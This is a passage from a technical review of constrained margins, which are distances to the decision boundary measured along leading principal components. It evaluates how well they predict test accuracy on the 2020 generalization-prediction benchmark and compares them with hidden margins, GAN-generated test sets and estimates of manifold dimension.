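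Crawford and colleagues didn't measure distances from a manifold, and a network-specific perturbation isn't necessarily off the manifold. Weights left over from the random initialisation would produce off-manifold perturbations that differ between networks, because each network starts with different weights. But overfitting could produce network-specific errors on the manifold.

### Tests with diffusion models

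For larger images, recent studies have used diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *NatADiff* (2025) uses one to generate natural-looking images that ImageNet classifiers misclassify, and the same image often works on several classifiers. This suggests that large networks also make errors on or near the manifold. But when the method pushed harder towards the wrong class, the pictures sometimes contained an object of that class, so the classifier's answer was no longer clearly wrong. In some of the other errors, the classifier confused similar dog breeds. The method generates new pictures instead of altering existing ones, so it doesn't give a margin.

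Diffusion models can also serve as a defence, because if an adversarial perturbation points off the manifold, removing noise should bring the image back towards the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the models instead moved CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with small perturbations further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, random noise of the same maximum size per pixel value gave almost the same result as an adversarial perturbation. The models moved randomly perturbed images closer to the originals only when the perturbations were much larger.

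The increase in distance doesn't show that the perturbations were on the manifold. A diffusion model may remove the off-manifold part of a perturbation but produce a slightly different natural image that is further from the original than the perturbed image was. The similarity between adversarial and random perturbations is more informative. It agrees with the measurements on FONTS and with those using Shamir and colleagues' autoencoders, where adversarial displacements were about as perpendicular to the manifold as random ones.

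## Restricting the search to high-variance directions

If the shortest path to the boundary tends to leave the data manifold, one remedy is to search only in directions that follow the data. Mouton and colleagues proposed a margin restricted in this way, the constrained margin, at the AAAI conference in 2024. They reason that a distance can be informative about accuracy on new images only if it is measured along directions that are useful for describing the data. They use variance as a proxy for usefulness, so they search along the directions in which the training images vary most. They find these directions with principal component analysis, which does not use the class labels.

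### Moving an image along a few components

The method starts by normalising the training images in the same way as for training the networks. For CINIC-10, that means scaling the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. For the other datasets, it means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The next step is to compute the principal components of the normalised images and keep the first $m$, written $p_1$ to $p_m$, each with length 1. The search may then only reach points of the form

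$$\hat x = x + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\beta_k\,p_k,$$

where $x$ is the original image and the $\beta_k$ are any numbers. The constrained margin is the length of the shortest such displacement that produces a tie and keeps every pixel value within its valid range. Because the components are perpendicular and have length 1, this length is simply $\sqrt{\beta_1^2+\dots+\beta_m^2}$.

The method restricts only the displacement, not the image. With $m = 5$ on CIFAR-10, $\hat x$ still has 3,072 pixel values and keeps the original's coordinates along the other 3,067 components. Reducing the image as well would turn it into a blur made of five patterns. The network never trained on such blurs, so we could learn little from its scores for them about how it classifies photographs.

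The search covers a flat $m$-dimensional slice of pixel space that passes through the image. The slices through different images are parallel because the search uses the same $m$ directions for every image.

### The first-order formula

The first-order estimate of the unrestricted margin needs only a small change. Let $P$ be the matrix whose $m$ rows are the components, and let $\beta$ be the list of coefficients, so that the displacement is $P^{T}\beta$. Close to $x$, the logit difference $g$ is nearly linear:

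$$g(x+P^{T}\beta)\approx g(x)+\nabla g(x)\cdot P^{T}\beta = g(x)+\big(P\,\nabla g(x)\big)\cdot\beta.$$

The vector $P\,\nabla g(x)$ contains just $m$ numbers, the slopes of $g$ along the $m$ components. From here the argument is the same as for the unrestricted estimate, with this vector in place of the full gradient, and the shortest $\beta$ that produces a tie has length

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{g(x)}{\|P\,\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

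This is the formula $g/\|w_{\text{on}}\|$ for a linear classifier, with the leading components in the role of the manifold.

One has to project the gradient onto the high-variance directions before computing its norm. In the earlier three-coordinate example, classifier A had a logit difference of 2 and a gradient of (1, 0, 4), and the data varied only in the first two coordinates. Projecting the gradient first leaves (1, 0), which has norm 1 and gives the correct distance of 2. Computing the unrestricted step and then deleting its third coordinate would leave a displacement of length 2/17, or about 0.12, which would lower the logit difference only from 2 to 1.88.

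By the rule for random subspaces, even five random directions on CIFAR-10 would lengthen the margin by a factor of about √(3,072/5), or 25.

### The iterative search

The first-order estimate gets worse as the path gets longer, and constrained paths are long. Mouton and colleagues therefore adapt the iterative search from DeepFool. It starts at the original image, which the network assigns to class $i$, and repeats five steps:

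1. For every rival class $j$, compute the logit difference $g_j = f_i - f_j$ at the current point and its projected gradient $w_j = P\,\nabla g_j$.
2. Pick the rival $l$ with the smallest $|g_j|/\|w_j\|$, which is the nearest one by the first-order estimate.
3. Turn the step towards that rival back into a change of pixel values, and take a fraction $\gamma$ of it:

$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x-\gamma\,\frac{g_l}{\|w_l\|^2}\,P^{T}w_l.$$

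4. Clip every pixel value to the range found in the dataset.
5. Measure the distance from the original image, and the gap that remains between the score of class $i$ and that of its highest-scoring rival.

The plus sign in the third step of the published algorithm should be a minus sign. The algorithm defines the gradient as the predicted class's gradient minus the rival's, so adding a multiple of it increases the logit difference and moves the image away from the boundary. For a linear logit difference that starts at 2, with the paper's value of $\gamma = 0.25$, the printed update gives 2.5 and then 3.13. With a minus sign, the values are 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 and so on towards zero.

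The sign error probably comes from mixing two conventions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined DeepFool with the rival class's gradient minus the predicted class's, which makes a plus sign correct. The derivation in Mouton's thesis also has the right direction. The software presumably does too, since the printed update would never have reached a boundary in the linear example.

The sign of $g_l$ also matters, because it lets the search step back after crossing the boundary. An earlier version of the algorithm by Mouton and colleagues used the absolute value of $g_l$, so it could not step back.

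The search ends when the score gap stops shrinking, when the distance changes by less than a set tolerance, or after 100 rounds. It usually takes 2 to 10 rounds. The tolerance is 0.01 for most datasets and 0.001 for CINIC-10, where distances are about ten times smaller because the data is normalised differently. Mouton found that with a tolerance of 0.01 on CINIC-10, the unrestricted search stopped while still rather far from the boundary.

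When the logit difference is linear, each round covers a quarter of the remaining distance. A change of less than 0.01 means less than 0.04 was left before that round, so the search stops slightly short of the boundary. This shouldn't matter much for comparing networks, because the shortfall is small and similar for all of them.

Mouton and colleagues took one to two minutes per network to compute the constrained margins on a single Nvidia A30, a data-centre graphics processor, so all 550 networks in the benchmark would take between 9 and 18 hours. Projecting the gradient takes almost no time compared with computing it. The hidden margins in Mouton's thesis, computed with the iterative search, took about ten days for two step sizes on the same type of processor.

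### What clipping does

Clipping hardly affects an unrestricted search, which ends so close to the original image that few pixel values reach their limits. A restricted search moves much further from the original, so without clipping it could end at an invalid image with pixels darker than black.

Mouton and colleagues computed constrained and unrestricted margins with and without clipping. Clipping raised the average rank correlation between constrained margins and test accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66. Most of that gain came from Fashion-MNIST, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.60. For unrestricted margins, the average stayed at 0.09.

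Fashion-MNIST images show a single item of clothing on a black background, so many of their pixel values are already at the lower limit. Under the definition, a combination of components is invalid if it lowers even one black pixel. Only four components are available for Fashion-MNIST, so some images may have no valid combination that reaches the boundary. The algorithm avoids this problem by resetting the lowered pixels to black, but the displacement is then no longer an exact combination of the four components. The reported number is therefore the distance to a point near the slice, and could be shorter than the constrained margin as defined.

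### How many components to keep

To choose $m$, Mouton and colleagues plot the variance of each component in decreasing order on a logarithmic scale. They then use an existing algorithm, Kneedle, to find the elbow, where a steep initial fall turns into a long, gentle decline. The resulting values of $m$ are very small.

| Dataset | Content | Components kept |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with or without augmentation | Small photographs in ten classes | 5 |
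| CINIC-10 | Larger collection similar to CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale clothing | 4 |
| Oxford Flowers | Flowers | 8 |
| Oxford Pets | Cats and dogs | 3 |

Five components are far too few to describe a CIFAR-10 image. Melamed and colleagues needed 98 to account for 90% of the variance. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) report in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* that the first five account for 90%, but they probably didn't subtract the average image first. The average CIFAR-10 image is mid-grey, which is far from zero, so leaving it in makes the first component look much more important than it is.

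The benchmark has four tasks for developing a measure and four for testing it, and Mouton chose the elbow rule using only the development tasks. On three of those, the ranking of the networks was best with two to five components, close to the number the rule selects. On the fourth, the ranking kept improving up to 270 components.

The fourth task, the exception, uses CINIC-10, as does one of the other three. The main difference between these two tasks is that the networks in one were trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and those in the other were trained without it. Both tasks have the same principal components and the same elbow. The best number of components must therefore depend partly on the networks, so no rule based on the data alone can determine it. Mouton doesn't know why the best number differs between the two tasks.

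### What the boundary points look like

Mouton took ten training images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and showed the boundary points that both searches found, using the most accurate network for each dataset. The boundary points from the unrestricted search look identical to the original images, while those from the restricted search are visibly different.

On CIFAR-10, the constrained search seems to erase or black out important parts of some pictures and shifts the colours of others. On Fashion-MNIST, it adds faint shapes from other classes. The classifier labels a pair of trousers "ankle boot" after the search adds a faint shoe, and labels several items "pullover" or "shirt" after it adds pale sleeves. The two searches don't always lead to the same new class.

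The components themselves explain much of this. Ramesh and colleagues found that the leading components of image datasets overlap strongly with low spatial frequencies, or patterns that change slowly across the picture. Adding or subtracting a few such patterns can darken one side of a photograph or tint all of it, but it can't change the outline of a dog. Clipping probably contributes to the blacked-out areas, because it makes every pixel that the search pushes below the lower limit equally black. In Fashion-MNIST, the items are centred on a plain background, so the patterns with the most variance are likely to be the rough outlines of garments.

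Mouton concludes from the CIFAR-10 pictures that colour is very important to convolutional networks, but the pictures are weak evidence for this. A search limited to five smooth patterns can change little except colour and brightness, so any network whose prediction changes under it would seem to depend on them.

The pictures are better evidence about the manifold. A tinted photograph could be real, but no real product image could show trousers with a transparent shoe on top. The trousers image is therefore a boundary point off the manifold, even though the path to it uses only high-variance directions.

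### When high variance is misleading

Mouton constructs two artificial datasets to show how the method could fail. In both, the first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the other coordinates are noise with mean zero. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.1 in the first dataset and 10 in the second. The classifier uses only the first coordinate, so its boundary is the plane where that coordinate is zero. It makes no errors on either dataset, and the unrestricted margin of every point is 1.

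The variance of the first coordinate is 1 in both datasets. In the first dataset, the noise has a variance of only 0.01, so the first principal component runs from one class to the other, and the constrained margin along it is 1, which is correct. In the second dataset, the classes are just as far apart, but the noise has a variance of 100, so the first component follows the noise, parallel to the boundary. If the component were exactly parallel, a search along it would never reach the boundary, but a component computed from a finite sample is slightly tilted. With 10,000 points in two dimensions, the typical tilt is about one part in a thousand, so the constrained margin would be around 1,000.

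Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance would remove the difference in this example, but not if the second dataset were rotated by 45°. The two coordinates would then already have equal variance, and the noise would still run along a diagonal.

Mouton replies that such cases don't typically occur in natural image datasets, and cites the generally strong predictive results as evidence. The published paper by Mouton and colleagues makes the claim more firmly, omitting "typically". This evidence is indirect, because good rankings on most tasks don't show that the leading components contain the information needed to tell the classes apart.

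A better defence is that researchers use constrained margins to compare several networks on the same dataset, whereas the example compares one classifier on two datasets. Suppose a second classifier on the noisy dataset gives the noise coordinate a weight of 0.2 and the useful coordinate a weight of 1. It misclassifies about 31% of points, and its average constrained margin over the points it gets right is about 10, compared with around 1,000 for the perfect classifier. The constrained margin ranks the two classifiers correctly, although neither value measures how far apart the classes are. Much of what the measure does may be to reward networks for not reacting to large, irrelevant variation.

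The defence fails for networks that differ only in directions outside the chosen components. If two networks have the same slopes along the five leading components but one is too sensitive to fine texture, their first-order constrained margins can be equal even though their accuracies differ.

### Is high variance useful in real images?

Two studies from 2024 tested more directly where the class information in images lies by training networks on images with part of the principal component spectrum removed. Their conclusions seem to be opposite.

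*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) compares image classification using only the leading or only the trailing components of the images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a network reached 45% test accuracy with the leading components that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the trailing components that explain 20%. The trailing components also did better on the other datasets, except those whose images have no background. This exception makes sense, because a large area of sky or grass adds a lot of variance but often provides little information about the object in front of it.

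Ramesh and colleagues divided the components of CIFAR-10 into bands with equal numbers of components. Accuracy was highest for the leading band and fell with each band after it. Accuracy on the last band was still 20%, twice what guessing would give.

The results differ mainly because the two studies divide the spectrum differently. On CIFAR-10, the leading 90% of the variance takes 98 components, while the trailing 20% would take more than 2,970. Splitting by share of variance therefore gives the trailing part about thirty times as many dimensions. Both results can be true if each leading component carries more class information than each trailing one, but the thousands of trailing components carry more in total.

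If the search for constrained margins can use only five components, the first five are probably the best choice on CIFAR-10. But they leave out much of what distinguishes the classes, and they leave out more for detailed photographs with backgrounds than for images of clothing on a black background.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that networks trained on complete images mostly used the leading part of the spectrum, although class information is spread over all of it. This supports the method, because a margin should measure sensitivity to patterns that the network relies on, and these seem to be concentrated in the directions that the constrained search covers.

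### One flat subspace for all classes

Even if high-variance directions were always useful, a few fixed directions would be a crude model of a curved manifold. Suppose the data lie on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The first principal component runs along its length. This direction is tangent to the ellipse at the midpoints of the two long sides but perpendicular to it at the two narrow ends, where a search constrained to this direction ($m = 1$) would leave the ellipse immediately.

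Keeping both components would include the tangent direction at every point, but it would also include every other direction in the plane, so the search would be unrestricted. The same problem generally arises on a curved manifold for any method that uses the same directions everywhere. Keeping few components excludes some tangent directions, and keeping enough to include them also admits off-manifold directions.

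Constrained margins use three to eight components, which puts them at the first extreme. If the intrinsic dimension of a CIFAR-10 class is about 20, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, a five-dimensional subspace can't contain more than a quarter of the directions in which an image of that class can vary. Small shifts and rotations of an object are largely missing from the subspace, because they change an image mostly along its edges, which are in different places in every picture.

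The directions are also the same for every class. Adding a sleeve-shaped pattern is a plausible change to a shirt, whose sleeves can be wider or narrower, but not to trousers. Because the method computes the components from all the training images together, they mix changes that are plausible for a given class with changes that are not. Much of their variance can come from differences between classes. Following these directions may help the search find a rival class, but if the classes lie on separate manifolds, it takes the search straight across the gap between them.

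The length of the path makes all of this worse, since even a true tangent direction eventually leaves a curved manifold.

Mouton says the natural next step is a better approximation of the manifold, but that it is unclear how to combine one with the first-order estimate or DeepFool. Both methods calculate a straight step from a gradient, and a curved model of the data has no fixed set of straight directions to project that gradient onto.

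## How well restricted margins predict test accuracy

Constrained margins use only three to eight fixed directions to model the data, yet they predict test accuracy much better than unrestricted margins. This result comes from the same public benchmark of 550 trained networks on which unrestricted margins did poorly.

### The 2020 challenge

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe the benchmark in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. They built it for a contest called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training images, with no access to test images, and returned a single number. This number was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap.

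The networks are grouped into eight tasks, whose numbering skips Task 3. Networks in the same task share a dataset and a general design but differ in settings such as depth, batch size (the number of images per training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Task | Images | Design | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 96 | 66.8–86.3% |
| 2 | SVHN | Network in Network | 54 | 70.3–95.1% |
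| 4 | CINIC-10 | Fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | 96 | 53.9–67.9% |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | Fully convolutional, without batch normalisation | 64 | 25.3–66.7% |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | Network in Network | 96 | 58.4–73.9% |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | Network in Network | 48 | 44.8–51.8% |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | VGG-like | 64 | 90.4–93.6% |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | Network in Network | 32 | 84.4–93.1% |

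All three designs are convolutional. The VGG-like networks end in fully connected layers, while Network in Network designs average each feature over the whole image near the end.

The organisers trained every network until it made almost no errors on its training images. Training accuracy therefore does not indicate which network is better, and ranking by generalization gap is practically the same as ranking by test accuracy. According to Jiang and colleagues, two networks of the same design that both reach 100% training accuracy can differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

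Entrants could develop their measures on Tasks 1 to 5, but only the score on Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner.

### Two ways to score a ranking

Kendall's rank correlation compares networks in pairs. Suppose four networks have test accuracies of 80%, 82%, 85% and 90%, and mean margins of 1.0, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.9. The more accurate network has the larger margin in five of the six pairs and the smaller margin in one, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A correlation of $\tau$ means that a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs is in the right order. A correlation of 0.66 therefore corresponds to 83% of pairs and one of 0.24 to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

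A measure can correlate highly with test accuracy by tracking a single setting, such as depth. Suppose ten networks have two layers, ten have six, and the deeper ones are always more accurate. A measure that only counts layers, and breaks ties at random, would correctly order all 100 pairs of unequal depth and about half of the 90 pairs of equal depth. Its correlation would be about 0.53.

Conditional mutual information keeps a measure from scoring well just because it tracks a setting such as depth. It sorts the networks into groups that share the values of two settings, such as depth and batch size. Within the groups, it calculates how much information the measure's ranking of two networks gives about which has the larger generalization gap. Counting layers scores 0 when depth is one of the two settings, because all networks in a group then have the same number of layers. The final score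 is the lowest over all choices of two settings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The scale is harsher than it looks. If a measure orders a share $p$ of the pairs correctly in every group, its score is

$$100\,\big[1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big],$$

which is 19 for 75% of pairs, 28 for 80% and 53 for 90%. The formula also gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so a measure that is reliably wrong scores as well as one that is reliably right. About a quarter of the small rise in mutual information that Mouton got by computing unrestricted margins more accurately came from Tasks 1 and 6, where the rank correlation became more negative.

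### Results by task

Mouton and colleagues ranked the networks by mean constrained margin and compared these rankings with those from unrestricted and hidden margins. The table gives the rank correlations with test accuracy.

| Task | Constrained | Unrestricted | Hidden, first layer | Hidden, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
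| 5 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Constrained margins predict test accuracy better than unrestricted ones on seven of the eight tasks, often much better. On Task 1, the unrestricted ranking is no better than chance, while the constrained ranking orders 90% of the pairs correctly.

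These averages aren't fully comparable, because the constrained margins come from the iterative search and the others from the first-order estimate. With the first-order estimate throughout, the averages are 0.58 for constrained, 0.24 for unrestricted and 0.51 for first-layer hidden margins. With the iterative search throughout, they are 0.66, 0.19 and 0.53. (An earlier run of the iterative search gave 0.09 for unrestricted margins, probably because it stopped too soon on CINIC-10.) Constrained margins have a large advantage over unrestricted margins with both methods.

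The advantage over hidden margins depends more on the method. With the first-order estimate, constrained margins have an average mutual information of 17.6, only slightly more than the 16.8 of hidden margins. The iterative search raises the score of constrained margins to 28.1, while that of hidden margins barely changes, at 16.7. An accurate search should matter more for constrained margins because their paths to the boundary are longer. The improvement also suggests that the distance to the boundary contains information about accuracy that the slope at the image lacks.

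The number of images matters much less. On most of the development tasks, the correlation levelled off at 500 to 1,000 images per network, well below the 5,000 that Mouton and colleagues normally used.

### The choice of hidden layer

Constrained margins beat first-layer hidden margins on six of the eight tasks. If the two were equally good, constrained margins would win at least six by chance about one time in seven. The stronger argument against hidden margins is that their performance depends on the layer. On Task 4, the correlation is 0.80 for the first layer and 0.11 for the last, while on Task 1 it is 0.58 for the first and 0.83 for the last. Mouton knows of no way to tell in advance which layer will work.

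Mouton and colleagues tried four options for measuring hidden margins: the first layer, the last layer, the average of three equally spaced layers, and the average of all layers. Choosing the best option for each task in hindsight would give first-order hidden margins an average score of 0.59. That is below the 0.66 for constrained margins with the iterative search, but about the same as the 0.58 for first-order constrained margins.

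Hidden margins predict test accuracy much better when the accuracy of some of the networks is already known. Mouton took two statistics of the hidden margins at each of three layers, fitted a linear formula to two-thirds of a task's networks and used it to predict the test accuracy of the rest. The predictions explained between 63% and 93% of the variation in accuracy on six tasks, but only 38% on Task 7 and 30% on Task 8. On Task 4, they explained 91%, although averaging the hidden margins over the same kind of three-layer selection gives a rank correlation of only 0.18. Hidden margins evidently contain information about test accuracy, but the right way to weight the layers differs from task to task. Mouton didn't test constrained margins in this way.

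### Do the directions matter?

Restricting the search to a few arbitrary directions would also lengthen the margin, so the improvement could come from the restriction itself rather than from the choice of directions. Mouton tested this on Tasks 1 and 6, where constrained margins predict test accuracy far better than unrestricted ones.

One test restricted the boundary search to ten consecutive principal components at a time, such as 1 to 10 or 100 to 109. The first ten gave the best rankings of the networks by test accuracy, and the correlation between margin and accuracy fell steeply for later sets. On Task 1 the correlation became negative, so networks with a more distant boundary along those later components tended to be less accurate. Mouton and colleagues also found that the correlation declined on Task 4 in an earlier version of the test.

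Ten random components, with results averaged over ten draws, also gave much worse rankings than the leading ten. Later sets did even worse than random ones on Task 1 and about as badly on Task 6.

Mouton also started with the leading components and gradually added the rest. The added components made the rankings worse, and the correlation fell until it matched that of unrestricted margins. Only the final match was guaranteed, because a search along all 3,072 components is unrestricted.

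These results help to explain why unrestricted margins fail to predict test accuracy, since the shortest displacements lie mostly along the middle and lowest components. On Task 4, the mean margin dropped rapidly after the first few sets of components, so the boundary is much closer along the middle ones. An unrestricted search therefore tends to find directions in which distance is only weakly related to accuracy, or in which larger distances even go with lower accuracy.

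The tests don't cover the lowest two-thirds of the components. Beyond about the thousandth component, the search had trouble finding any boundary point with valid pixel values.

The random sets are also not a fully separate control. Ten random components out of 3,072 have only about a 3% chance of including any of the leading ten, so this test again compares high variance with low variance. Because the leading components tend to be smooth patterns, another useful control would be to search along a few smooth patterns that don't come from the data, such as broad waves of brightness. If margins along these patterns ranked the networks equally well, constrained margins would be measuring sensitivity to smooth changes in general, and the link to the data manifold would be much weaker.

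### Comparison with other measures

Scores on the development tasks can be misleading because entrants could adjust their measures to those tasks. The challenge's runner-up averaged 39.0 on them but only 10.2 on the held-out tasks. Mouton chose all the settings for constrained margins without using the held-out tasks (Tasks 6 to 9), and the measure's average score hardly differs between the development tasks (29.1) and the held-out ones (27.2).

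The table compares mutual information on the held-out tasks. Natekar and Sharma, the winning team, multiplied a measure of how classes cluster inside the network by the network's accuracy on even blends of two training images from the same class. They also entered a version of hidden margins computed on blends. Schiff and colleagues later developed a measure based on how accuracy changes with the proportions of the blend.

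| Measure | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 | Task 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained margin | 30.7 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 51.5 | 27.2 |
| Schiff and colleagues | 40.1 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Winning entry | 44.0 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 25.9 | 22.9 |
| Hidden margins on blends | 11.5 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 13.9 |

Constrained margins have the highest average, but only because of Task 9, which has just 32 networks. Over the other three tasks, they average 19.1, behind the winning entry at 21.9 and Schiff and colleagues' method at 21.2. Constrained margins therefore seem about as good as the best of the other methods. They also use no artificial images, which makes it easier to say what they measure.

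### Accuracy on generated images

A more direct way to predict test accuracy is to make a substitute test set. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues did this in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained a GAN on the same labelled images as the classifiers, generated new images of each class, and used a classifier's accuracy on these as the prediction of its test accuracy.

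The predictions were good across VGG networks, residual networks and several other designs. With one GAN per dataset, the rank correlation was 0.85 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.80 for Tiny ImageNet classifiers.

For the challenge, Zhang and colleagues used the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on generated images. They left out Tasks 6 and 7, whose small training sets and uneven class sizes made it hard to train a GAN. The scores are again mutual information.

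| Task | Generated images | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 34.7 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 13.4 |
| 9 | 33.5 | 51.5 |

Generated images have the higher average, 44.6 against 30.2. On the two held-out tasks in the table, the averages are nearly equal, at 31.9 and 32.4. But the distinction between held-out and other tasks doesn't matter for Zhang and colleagues' method, because they used default GAN settings and tuned nothing on any task. Zhang and colleagues do suggest that the designers of those defaults had images like CIFAR-10 in mind, which could have helped on some tasks.

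They also compared their method with hidden margins on a second benchmark of 756 networks, 540 of which are residual networks with 32 layers. The goal there is to predict accuracy as a number. In cross-validation, a linear formula based on accuracy on generated images explained 92% to 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 81% to 96% for the best formula based on hidden margins.

It is surprising that this works, because GANs often reproduce only part of the variety in their training data. Zhang and colleagues compared images using the internal features of classifiers that fit their training data well. The generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were, even though the GAN had learned only from the training images. This is probably because a classifier treats the images it was fitted to differently from images it has not seen, which include both the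 generated images and the test images.

Mouton leaves generated images out of the comparison because they don't link accuracy to any property of the network. That makes sense if the aim is to explain generalization, but someone who only wants to choose the best network and has enough data to train a GAN has little reason to prefer constrained margins.

### Task 5 and batch normalisation

Task 5 is the only task on which unrestricted margins predict test accuracy better than constrained ones, with a correlation of 0.36 against 0.23. When both are measured with the iterative search, the gap widens to 0.44 against 0.22. Some of this could be chance, since the correlation between random rankings of 64 networks has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

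The low score itself is harder to justify because test accuracy in Task 5 ranges from 25% to 67%, the widest spread in the benchmark, which should make the networks easy to tell apart. First-layer hidden margins reach 0.54, and generated images have a mutual information of 53.6, compared with 4.8 for constrained margins. The networks differ in how they treat images that resemble the data, but a search along five components misses most of that difference. Even with the best number of components, the first-order correlation is only 0.40, barely above the first-order score of unrestricted margins.

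Batch normalisation is the obvious candidate to explain the difference between Tasks 4 and 5, but Mouton couldn't check its effect on the other tasks. The organisers merged the normalisation into the networks' weights, so you can't tell from a finished network whether it used batch normalisation.

Constrained margins have little advantage on Task 4 either, with 0.67 against 0.63 for unrestricted margins. On the six tasks that don't use CINIC-10, constrained margins average 0.73 and unrestricted margins 0.16. Batch normalisation can't explain why the restriction helps so little on both CINIC-10 tasks. The cause could be the dataset or the design of the networks. The benchmark has no task that would separate the two explanations, because the CINIC-10 tasks are also the only ones with fully convolutional networks that keep the image at full resolution throughout.

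### Depth and other settings

Mouton compared networks that differ in only one setting to find out which settings cause errors. The correlation averaged over all these comparisons was 0.60 for constrained margins, 0.46 for first-layer hidden margins and 0.21 for unrestricted margins.

No setting made constrained margins predict poorly on every task. For networks that differ only in weight decay, the margins gave a perfect ranking on Task 9, but correlations of 0.46 on Task 1 and −0.13 on Task 4. The original paper by Mouton and colleagues named depth as the one exception on tasks where the method works well, but these results are less consistent, and success seems to depend on the combination of dataset and network design.

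The correlations obscure a problem with comparing networks of different depths. In Task 1, networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six follow different curves when test accuracy is plotted against constrained margin, so the same margin corresponds to different accuracies at different depths. When two networks differ only in depth, ranking them by margin still identifies the more accurate one about 90% of the time. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater when a shallow network and a deep one also differ in other ways, because the offset between the curves can outweigh a real difference in accuracy. The same pattern appears in Tasks 2, 4, 6 and 9, though it is weaker in Task 6.

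### Tasks with small differences in accuracy

Constrained margins have their lowest rank correlation on Task 5, followed by Tasks 7 and 8. In Tasks 7 and 8, the networks hardly differ in test accuracy. The 64 networks in Task 8 span only 3.2 percentage points, so neighbours in the ranking are on average 0.05 points apart, or five images in a test set of 10,000. A different sample of test images would reorder many of the networks, so even an ideal measure wouldn't match the official ranking exactly.

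Mouton points out that the other measures compared in the thesis also perform poorly on these tasks, and that none of them outperforms constrained margins on Task 8. But the small spread is only part of the explanation, because generated images have more than twice the mutual information of constrained margins on that task. The official ranking therefore contains information that constrained margins don't capture.

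### Larger networks and training

All the networks in the challenge are small by current standards, with 2 to 12 convolutional layers and input images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. None has skip connections, the shortcuts past one or more layers that define residual networks. Mouton left out residual networks because of the computation they require and didn't test transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The leading components may also be less useful for large photographs with backgrounds.

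Mouton suggests adding constrained margins to the training objective but doesn't test this. On the three tasks with the weakest results, no network had both a large constrained margin and low test accuracy, which Mouton takes as a hint that a larger constrained margin may always be beneficial. However, the networks in the benchmark weren't trained to maximise that margin, and a measure can stop predicting test accuracy well once training optimises it. Elsayed and colleagues had already used training to enlarge unrestricted and hidden margins, without a significant gain in test accuracy. Because the constrained margin depends on only five smooth components, a network could enlarge it just by reacting less to overall colour and brightness, while still making the same errors on shapes and textures.

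## Other ways to estimate the manifold

Constrained margins use the same three to eight directions for every image. A closer model of the data manifold would use as many directions as the images vary in and let those directions change from image to image, but even the number of directions is hard to estimate.

### Estimating the dimension

The participation ratio needs only the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of a set of images along its principal components:

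$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 10 if ten components have equal variance and the others have none. If one of the ten has variance 9 and the other nine have variance 1, the ratio falls to 18²/90, or 3.6, although the images still vary in ten directions. Curvature causes the opposite error. The curve with coordinates $\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t$ is one-dimensional, but over a full cycle its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so its participation ratio is 100.

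Neighbour-based estimates reduce the second problem by looking at small regions. In $d$ dimensions, the number of images within a distance $r$ of a given image grows like $r^d$ if the density is roughly constant. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within radius $T_2$, so it lies within distance $t$ with probability $(t/T_2)^d$, and the average of $\log(T_2/T_1)$ is $1/d$. The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates $d$ from this average, so an average of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20 dimensions.

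Pope and colleagues used a version by Levina and Bickel with $k$ neighbours. It compares the distance $T_k$ to the furthest of them with the distance $T_j$ to each nearer one, and the mean log ratio over all images is again the inverse of the dimension:

$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\operatorname{mean}_{x,\,j<k}\ \log\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}.$$

Their estimates are far below the number of pixel values, and they depend on $k$.

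| Dataset | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
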